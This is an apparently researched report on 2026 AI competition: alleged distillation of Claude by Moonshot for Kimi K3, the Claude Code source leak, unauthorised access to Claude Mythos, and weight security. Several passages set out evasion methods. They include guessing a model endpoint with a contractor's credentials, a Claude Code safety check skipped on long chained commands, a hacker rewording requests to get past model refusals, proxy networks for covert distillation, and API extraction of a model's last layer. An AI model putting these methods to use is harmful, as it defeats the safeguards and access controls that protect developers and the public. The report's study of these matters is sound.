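K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as GPT-3. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and only a few of them work on each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. This saves computing, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. Moonshot trained K3 to run at four bits per weight, so it needs about

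2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 TB

That is roughly 400 times what the smallest LLaMA needs at the same precision. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips, so most people can use this open-weight model only through a company that hosts it.

Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The post includes these scores:

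| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE (programming) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE Marathon (programming) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, as a rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |

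K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on six of the eight programming tests in the full list, and Fable 5 on three. Small differences in score mean little because the models often worked inside different programs. In at least one test, an older Claude model answered whenever Fable refused, which may have lowered Fable's score.

K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's independent index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

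The American and British government testers found a much wider gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The testers also gave K3 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 never got the engine to run code of its choosing, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. K3's safeguards were on, but they didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

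### What K3 did to prices

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable. Bank of America's analysts, cited by Fortune (2026), put K3 at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. These discounts are large, but smaller than that of R1, which cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1. K3 was also expensive for a Chinese model. Zhipu charged $4.40 for GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4.

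How much K3 saves on a task depends on the number of tokens it uses as well as the price per token. K3 launched with its longest reasoning setting on by default, and longer reasoning uses more tokens. If K3 needed twice as many output tokens as Fable for a task, the saving on output would fall from 70% to 40%. OpenAI also sold cheaper models than Sol. An analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* considered one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, both better and cheaper than K3.

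Copying can lower prices because a copier has less research to pay for. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent $18 billion since 2024 on computing for research and development, which they have to recover from customers. Publishing the weights lowers prices further, since any company with enough chips can then host the model and compete on price. But Chinese models' prices range from $0.87 to $15, which shows that size, efficiency and pricing strategy matter too. Nobody has worked out how much of K3's discount came from copying.

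### The White House's accusation

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" while developing K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he also said the company had acquired servers with NVIDIA's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, backed him and called Moonshot's conduct "industrial espionage".

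Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios published no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the day before that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. He may have meant only that the models' answers resembled each other, not that they contained deliberately hidden marks.

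Users publicly shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is good evidence that K3's training data included text written by Claude. It doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or how Moonshot got it, and some of it could have come from ordinary web pages.

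Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had denied distillation two days before Kratsios's post. After the post, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Most analysts found the accusation unlikely because the two releases were so close together, according to Liu (2026), in *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*.

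Two weeks is far too short for the original training of such a large model, so Moonshot can't have built K3 mainly from Fable, but it could still have used Fable during K3's development, which is what Kratsios alleged. Fine-tuning comes late, so a copier can add a new teacher model's answers near the end, and MiniMax had shown how quickly a company can switch to a new Claude model. The window was also probably longer than Xian suggested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) dates Fable's arrival to June, and the US government then restricted the model for a time, so 1 July may be when it became available again.

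Moonshot could also have learned from Claude without Fable. Anthropic said in September that the company was behind 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. But Claude's answers couldn't have taught Moonshot how to arrange a network of K3's size. Moonshot says its new architecture and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing into ability. K3 probably learned something useful from Claude, but the public evidence can't show how much, or that any of it came from Fable.

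### How researchers estimate the Chinese lag

The usual way to measure how far a Chinese model is behind is to find when American models first reached its score. Suppose the best American model scored 55 in November and its successor scored 65 in March. A straight line between them reaches 60 in January, so a Chinese model that scores 60 in July is six months behind.

The UK's AI Security Institute used this method with 70 tests of narrow skills to get its four-month figure for GLM-5.2's hacking, according to Import AI (2026). American government testers tested a broader set of abilities and put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale and gets an average of about seven months. The Hindustan Times gives a range of three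 to six months.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and abilities, and all of them depend on release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months, a personal estimate, to the American lead.

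It is much harder to say how large the lag would be without distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that it could almost double. ChinaTalk describes a similar result from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, and the reasoning behind it. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Going by how abilities have grown with computing in the past, IFP calculates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with small models distilled from R1, that distillation recovers about half:

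13 months − 6.5 months = 6.5 months

The answer is close to the lag that researchers observe. The sum also shows why computing matters less than the ratio of 16 to 1 might suggest. If every doubling of computing is worth the same amount of time, the lead is

lead = 13 × log₂(ratio) / log₂(16) = 3.25 × log₂(ratio) months

Halving the American advantage, from 16 times to 8 times, would then cost only 3.25 months.

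Both halves of IFP's calculation are uncertain. The past relationship between computing power and ability may not hold for these companies. DeepSeek's student models were much smaller than K3 and learned from DeepSeek's own model, whose reasoning traces were fully visible. Other advantages of following could explain part of the difference. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where riding behind someone takes less energy. A company that trails by a few months can read about methods that have already worked and buy training data and practice environments after their prices fall. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) estimates that a direct test comparing training with and without answers from American models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

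The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration's agenda, argues that the steady lag is evidence of distillation, because it fits a cycle in which Chinese companies distil each new American model and release the result a few months later. But the other forms of drafting would also produce a steady lag, as would two industries improving at the same rate from different starting points.

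By late November 2026 the lag seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimated it at up to nine months and reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 47 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their defences that autumn, so the timing fits the view that distillation had been helping. But the growing gap can't be attributed to the defences alone, because the United States had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and Artificial Analysis had changed its index in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores.

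### American customers and the leaders' revenue

American companies were using Moonshot's models well before K3. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used Kimi to build its Composer 2 model, and the delivery company DoorDash gives simpler tasks to Kimi K2.6, as Gordon reports. Thinking Machines also used Kimi K2.5, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the borrowing as going both ways.

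On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called this a security risk in a report. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They warned that removing the models later would take years and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work.

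Moonshot has earned fairly little from this popularity. In May its financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue at more than $200 million, and investors valued the company at more than $20 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. Anthropic went public in November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

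So copying hadn't stopped Anthropic from growing into one of the world's most valuable companies. These figures don't rule out harm, though. A company that downloads an open-weight model may pay its developer nothing, so sales that Anthropic loses to Kimi may not appear in Moonshot's accounts. Anthropic might also have charged more without cheap rivals. And because Moonshot was short of computing power, it had to stop taking new subscribers two days after K3's launch, which left some of the demand for a cheaper model unmet.

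Customers benefited from lower prices, and those who ran the weights themselves also gained control over their data. Many others stayed with the closed models. Moonshot admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two leaders, and a business that depends on a model may pay more for fewer mistakes.

### Following without overtaking

The Hindustan Times compares China's AI companies to water-skiers, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but can't pass it. A company that learns from the best existing model has nothing left to copy once it catches up.

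Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to agree. In July he told the company's AI staff not to distil other companies' models. The Chinese news outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with the leaders, and that ByteDance would struggle to surpass them that way. He accepted that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind. ByteDance can withstand this more easily than a start-up can, because its other businesses bring in money while its models improve.

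His decision is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes that The Information reported a different motive, to avoid angering the White House. ByteDance had also banned distilling closed models in 2023, having earlier distilled from OpenAI's products, so the July decision extended an existing rule.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar argument in 2024, before R1, when he said China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality. AI Under Heaven compares China's position to that of Soviet engineers, who stayed a generation behind because they were ordered to copy American chips exactly. The comparison fits poorly because Chinese companies don't copy models exactly, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have developed new designs. Reinforcement learning can also make a distilled model better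 than its teacher. K3 beat Fable on some of Moonshot's tests, although it remained behind overall.

A stronger reason to expect followers to stay behind is that they have far fewer chips. If they closed that gap, the experience they gained by following could help them overtake the leaders. A Chinese company that copied enough skill to automate its own AI research might also no longer need American models. But researchers at Chinese companies told the Hindustan Times that automated research may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have.

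A follower can do well commercially without overtaking the leader, because a model that is six months behind and much cheaper is good enough for many customers.

The argument matters for safety because American companies often cite China as a reason not to slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If Chinese progress depends partly on American models, an American slowdown would slow China too. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back new models for an extra six months to test them. If drafting saves Chinese companies about six months, they would lose six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

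That depends on the same uncertain estimates as the lag itself. It is also in tension with efforts to stop distillation. Those efforts should widen the American lead at first, but if they make Chinese companies less dependent on American models, an American slowdown would slow those companies less.

### What the law covers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models' answers to train competing systems. A company that opens accounts under false names breaks those terms, but suing a Chinese company over an American contract is slow, and a judgment may be hard to enforce. The terms also may not bind someone who gets the answers second-hand, as with Alpaca's training data.

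Copyright offers even less protection. Shen reports that several AI experts responded to Kratsios by pointing out that a model's output isn't copyrighted. American copyright law requires a human author, so text that Claude writes by itself generally has no copyright owner. The weakness of a trade secrets claim is that Anthropic sells Claude's answers to anyone who meets its conditions. The hidden reasoning is a better candidate because Anthropic tries to keep it secret, but no court has settled whether collecting it would count as theft.

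The government has options that don't depend on winning such a case. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. American suppliers then need a licence to sell the company controlled goods, which the department normally refuses. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but wouldn't by itself stop Americans from using weights it had already published.

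A second law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, allows tougher sanctions, including cutting a company off from the American financial system. The government first used it in February 2026. The law covers people who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets, and those who give the thieves substantial support. Wildeford and Bearman think these supporters could include proxy services. They favor using the law against distillers, but acknowledge that treating abilities extracted through a model's answers as a trade secret would be a new interpretation.

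Anthropic wants Congress to declare industrial-scale distillation illegal, according to AI Under Heaven. That would hardly be necessary if existing law clearly covered it.

Critics call American companies hypocritical because they trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking, and now object when others train on their models' output. According to the Hindustan Times, this is why few Chinese researchers think distilling American models is morally wrong. The criticism is fair on ownership, because a company that says it may learn from any text it can find has a weak case for stopping others from learning from its own. But it doesn't excuse fake identities, stolen payment cards or sending customers' private requests to another company without telling them.

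### Washington's response in 2026

Congress and the White House both acted in April. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish companies that extract American models' abilities without permission. The same day, the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation, and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner discussed distillation in her written testimony (Toner, 2026). A day later, Kratsios issued a memo in which he accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns and promised to help American companies defend themselves, partly by sharing information. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as part of a new round of technology controls.

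The administration didn't want to turn against open models in general, because many American companies use them. When Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, he also called legitimate distillation a "vital" part of open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate distillation could let the government punish particular Chinese companies without broadly restricting open-weight models.

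*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "open source is not open season on American IP". In a post on 23 July, he said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft, but he did not say when distillation becomes theft.

The talks in Chengdu that month didn't settle the question, and in September the FBI and two other agencies publicly accused Zhipu and three other companies.

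K3 also affected the debate over restrictions on American models. The government had temporarily put export controls on Fable after researchers at Amazon got around its safeguards, and had told OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Gordon thought K3 could lead Washington either to loosen such controls, so that American companies could stay ahead, or to act more harshly against Chinese companies. If Washington loosened the controls, copying would have harmed safety, because a rival's release would have weakened precautions that had nothing to do with that rival. Wildeford and Bearman describe the same risk inside companies that judge a release by the danger it adds to what is already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

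### China's position

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the American accusations had no evidence or legal basis. Like Xian, it pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. It promised to take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests.

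The ministry had a point about double standards, but it didn't address the fake accounts, which nobody needs in order to use an open-weight Chinese model.

On 1 August *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, went further and defended distillation as a legitimate technique that keeps AI development open to the whole world. AI Under Heaven argues that this conflicts with the party's own goal of technological self-reliance. The government may think that relying on American models for now is the quickest way to become self-reliant.

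Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Two days before the summit began, the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department referred the news agency to earlier statements, including Bessent's July warning, according to The Straits Times.

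## Claude Code and Claude Mythos: leaked source and unauthorised access, 2026

Anthropic lost control of some of its own material while it was accusing Chinese companies of copying Claude. In less than four weeks in spring 2026, it exposed a draft announcement of its next model, published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, and learned that outsiders were using Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release. There are no reports that anyone obtained a model's weights.

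### The draft announcement

On 26 March a Fortune reporter told Anthropic that nearly 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The company managed its website with an outside system that made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*. Most of the files were old images and logos, but one was a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos.

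In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to give organisations that defend software access first. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then confirmed it was testing the model with a few customers. Anthropic closed the file store the same day and blamed human error.

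The draft showed competitors what Anthropic was about to release and what the model was good at, 12 days before the official announcement. It didn't include instructions for building the model, so the harm was mostly embarrassment for Anthropic, which was publicly warning about hackers at the time.

### Half a million lines of source code

Claude Code is a program that lets a Claude model work on a customer's software by reading files, editing them and running commands. It runs on the customer's own computer, so every customer already had a copy of its code, but in a form that people can barely read. This is because developers pack such a program's files together and shorten the names inside them before publishing it. They can also produce a source map, which links the packed version to the original code and helps them trace faults.

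On 31 March Anthropic included the source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code by mistake. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the file was 59.8 megabytes and that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, posted a link to the code at 4:23 a.m. New York time. The code came to about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files.

Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it involved no customer data or passwords. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought someone had taken a shortcut past the normal release checks, which Anthropic denied. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*), so the checks had now failed twice on the same product.

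Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then people had copied the code on GitHub more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The company sent GitHub a copyright notice that named one repository and nearly 100 copies of it. GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had alleged that most or all of the copies infringed as much as the original did. Ars Technica reports that these included many legitimate copies of a repository Anthropic had made public, and that the removal was later reversed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* counts the removed repositories as leaked copies, which overstates how many held leaked code.

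Within hours, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, made the takedowns less useful by having OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, rewrite the core of Claude Code in another language, Python, and publishing the result as Claw-Code. About 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked it, and *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* describes it as the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history.

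Copyright protects the way a program is written but not the ideas behind it or what it does. A close translation can still infringe, while a new program written to do the same job generally doesn't. Claw-Code's makers say it contains no Anthropic files. heise's *Claude Code Leak* notes that AI had written the leaked code as well as the rewrite. Copyright requires a human author, so to stop anyone from translating Claude Code, Anthropic might first have to show how much of the code its engineers wrote.

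Meta had similar trouble removing LLaMA, but people who wanted LLaMA needed the original file because nobody could recreate its weights in an evening. A programmer with an AI tool can now write a new version of leaked source code almost as fast as a lawyer can get the original taken down.

### What the code revealed

The leaked code is what developers call a harness. It works in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of tools the model may use.
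2. The model replies with a tool it wants to use, such as a command to run.
3. The harness checks whether the command is allowed, runs it and sends back the result.
4. The model chooses its next step, and the loop repeats until the task is finished.

A rival could learn from the leaked code how Anthropic words its instructions, how Claude Code handles conversations that grow too long, and which commands need the user's permission. The code also contained unreleased features, including one called "dreaming" that consolidates what the program has learned from earlier tasks. Some of Claude Code's quality comes from this kind of engineering, so the leak probably saved competitors some experiments.

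Nobody could get Claude itself from the leaked code, because Claude Code is a harness that sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. A rival could connect the harness to a different model, but that model's abilities would limit the result. OpenAI and Google already publish the source of their own command-line programming tools, which suggests that they don't regard the harness as the main thing customers pay for.

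Anthropic's revenue grew after the leak, which VentureBeat called a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". Revenue was running at a reported $19 billion a year in March, and the $33.2 billion the company earned from January to September is equivalent to about $44 billion a year. It might have grown faster without the leak, but any loss was small compared with the growth.

The code was also useful to people looking for weaknesses. Within days, the security company Adversa AI found that Claude Code skipped some of its safety checks when a command contained more than 50 smaller ones. In the clearest documented misuse, criminals used the publicity to spread malware disguised as the leaked program, relying only on people's curiosity about the code.

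### How outsiders reached Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for security work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, its ability to find vulnerabilities came from its training in programming, reasoning and working autonomously.

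Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to large companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations. It offered them $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals had a comparable model. Anthropic gave a few organisations the full model from the start, unlike OpenAI, which began its staged release of GPT-2 by giving everyone a weak version.

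Outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos the same day. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since then. They belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models.

The group needed permission to send requests and the model's address. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and still had access through the company that had hired them. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group guessed the address from the format Anthropic used for its other models. It knew the format from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave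 unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to LiteLLM, a free software component Mercor used.

Bloomberg's source said the group was curious about new models and didn't want to cause damage. The group avoided questions about cybersecurity and asked Mythos for things like simple websites, hoping Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also said the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

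Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had detected no breach beyond those systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access on 23 April. The claim that the group used the model harmlessly comes from an anonymous person close to it. Anthropic didn't confirm or dispute this in its statements that week, although it should be able to tell from its own records what the users asked.

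David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people across the chosen companies probably had access. That reasoning is convincing. He also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. This is a guess, since the group had a member with working credentials and nobody has shown that a government got in that way. Still, a spy agency could recruit or impersonate a contractor, and it would have no reason to reveal its access.

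Because only access had leaked, Anthropic could shut the group out. Monitoring may also have limited what the group did, if its members avoided hacking questions for fear of being caught. But Anthropic seems to have learned of the access from the press two weeks later, so its monitoring apparently missed people making mundane requests.

### How long Mythos was exclusive

Other developers had comparable models sooner than Anthropic expected. *Anthropic Opens Claude Mythos To 150 Companies* reports that the company expected them within six to 12 months.

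| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| By 14 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, about as good in some outside tests | Early adopters |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, from the same class as Mythos | Anyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model |
| Late August | GLM-5.3, close to Mythos Preview in two tests of writing exploits | Anyone, with the weights |

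Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the 150 organisations that joined in June came from 15 countries and included power, healthcare and communications companies.

Whether OpenAI caught up in five weeks is disputed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cites outside tests suggesting that GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about 15 tests, mostly of writing exploits, into one scale, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and the ordinary GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The seven-month figure is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

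Epoch AI gives two reasons why others had rated the models equal. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which made any real difference hard to see. These are good explanations, but they don't rule out that the Cyber version of GPT-5.5 was closer to Mythos than the ordinary version was.

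Mythos Preview's lead at finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners also had a lot of free computing for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much computing. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used several AI tools on curl, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos worked better than those tools.

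If the trend had continued, other developers' models would have matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits around November. GLM-5.3 came close in August, so the restriction on unfiltered exploit-writing lasted between four and five months. For ordinary customers willing to accept Anthropic's filters, it lasted nine weeks. The restriction may have withheld little additional ability to find flaws.

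Tom Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that everyday hacking no longer needs the best model. His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The man gave vague instructions and said he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each by rewording the request.

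Uren is right that restricting Mythos did nothing to stop attacks like these. But when he wrote in June, open-weight models were still well behind at the hardest work, as Kimi K3's failures against Chrome showed in July. Defenders therefore still had some useful time to prepare for the attackers who most needed a model like Mythos.

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that by 20 May some security professionals thought the early alarm had been overblown. The absence of a wave of attacks in that first month is poor evidence either way, because almost no would-be attackers had the model. The time gained by restricting a model is also likely to shrink. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities doubled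 every eight months, and by February had cut this estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster rate.

### How developers protect weights

If the Discord group had copied the weights of Mythos, Anthropic could not have cut off the group's access to the model. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights sets out five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

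| Level | Attackers | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies, when the target is a top priority | $1 billion |

RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

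The size of a large model helps the defender. The four-bit weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes, or 11.2 trillion bits. A thief who could send 100 million bits a second out of the building would need

11.2 trillion ÷ 100 million = 112,000 seconds

or about 31 hours. If the developer capped the connection at a million bits a second, the theft would take 130 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice. The cap costs little, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. It doesn't help if someone can walk out with a disk, so developers also limit who may touch the files and require a second person to approve access.

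Developers seldom say which of RAND's levels they have reached. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard that included such a cap. The standard was meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically target the company. That is close to RAND's third level, except that it leaves out some of the insiders that level covers. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with certain dangerous abilities, but these recommendations don't show that the company has reached those levels.

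Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 stock market filing that hackers working for governments could obtain information about its models, or that someone could take a job there under a false identity. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, so the warning is not an admission that either has happened. It does suggest that Anthropic thought a determined state might get past its defences.

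As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to have been publicly confirmed. Intruders stole NovelAI's weights in 2022, but that was a small company's adaptation of an open image model. The lack of a public case is only modestly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the developer may never notice. A government that stole a model would also want to keep it secret.

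### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was of confidential documents, not model weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he copied thousands of pages to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while dealing secretly with Chinese technology companies. He later started a company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology.

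The documents covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work together, and a custom network card that moves data between them. This is knowledge of how to build the machines that train models, and it stays useful from one model to the next.

Prosecutors said Ding pasted the material into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which kept Google's systems from detecting the copying immediately. They also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped him, because a few thousand pages take up almost no space.

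### Recovering one layer through an API

An outsider can also work out a small part of a model's weights from its answers. Carlini and colleagues used this method in 2024 to recover the last layer of language models that OpenAI was selling.

Just before a model chooses its next token, it has reduced everything it has read to a list of *d* numbers, *h*. The last layer is a matrix *W* that turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

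z = W h

There are tens of thousands of tokens but only a thousand or so numbers in *h*, so the scores can't all vary independently. Suppose an invented model has three tokens and *d* = 2, and one prompt produces the scores (1, 0, 2) while another produces (0, 1, 1). Every other set of scores is a mixture of these two, such as (2, 3, 7), and the third score always equals twice the first plus the second. Someone who spots this rule knows that *d* is 2 without seeing inside the model.

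Carlini and colleagues did the same at full size. They collected scores for more than *d* prompts and calculated how many independent patterns the scores contained, which equals *d*. They could also recover *W* from these patterns, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. OpenAI's service showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores by raising each token's score until it appeared among the most likely.

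The attack cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models and showed that *d* was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found *d* and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost under $2,000. They told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

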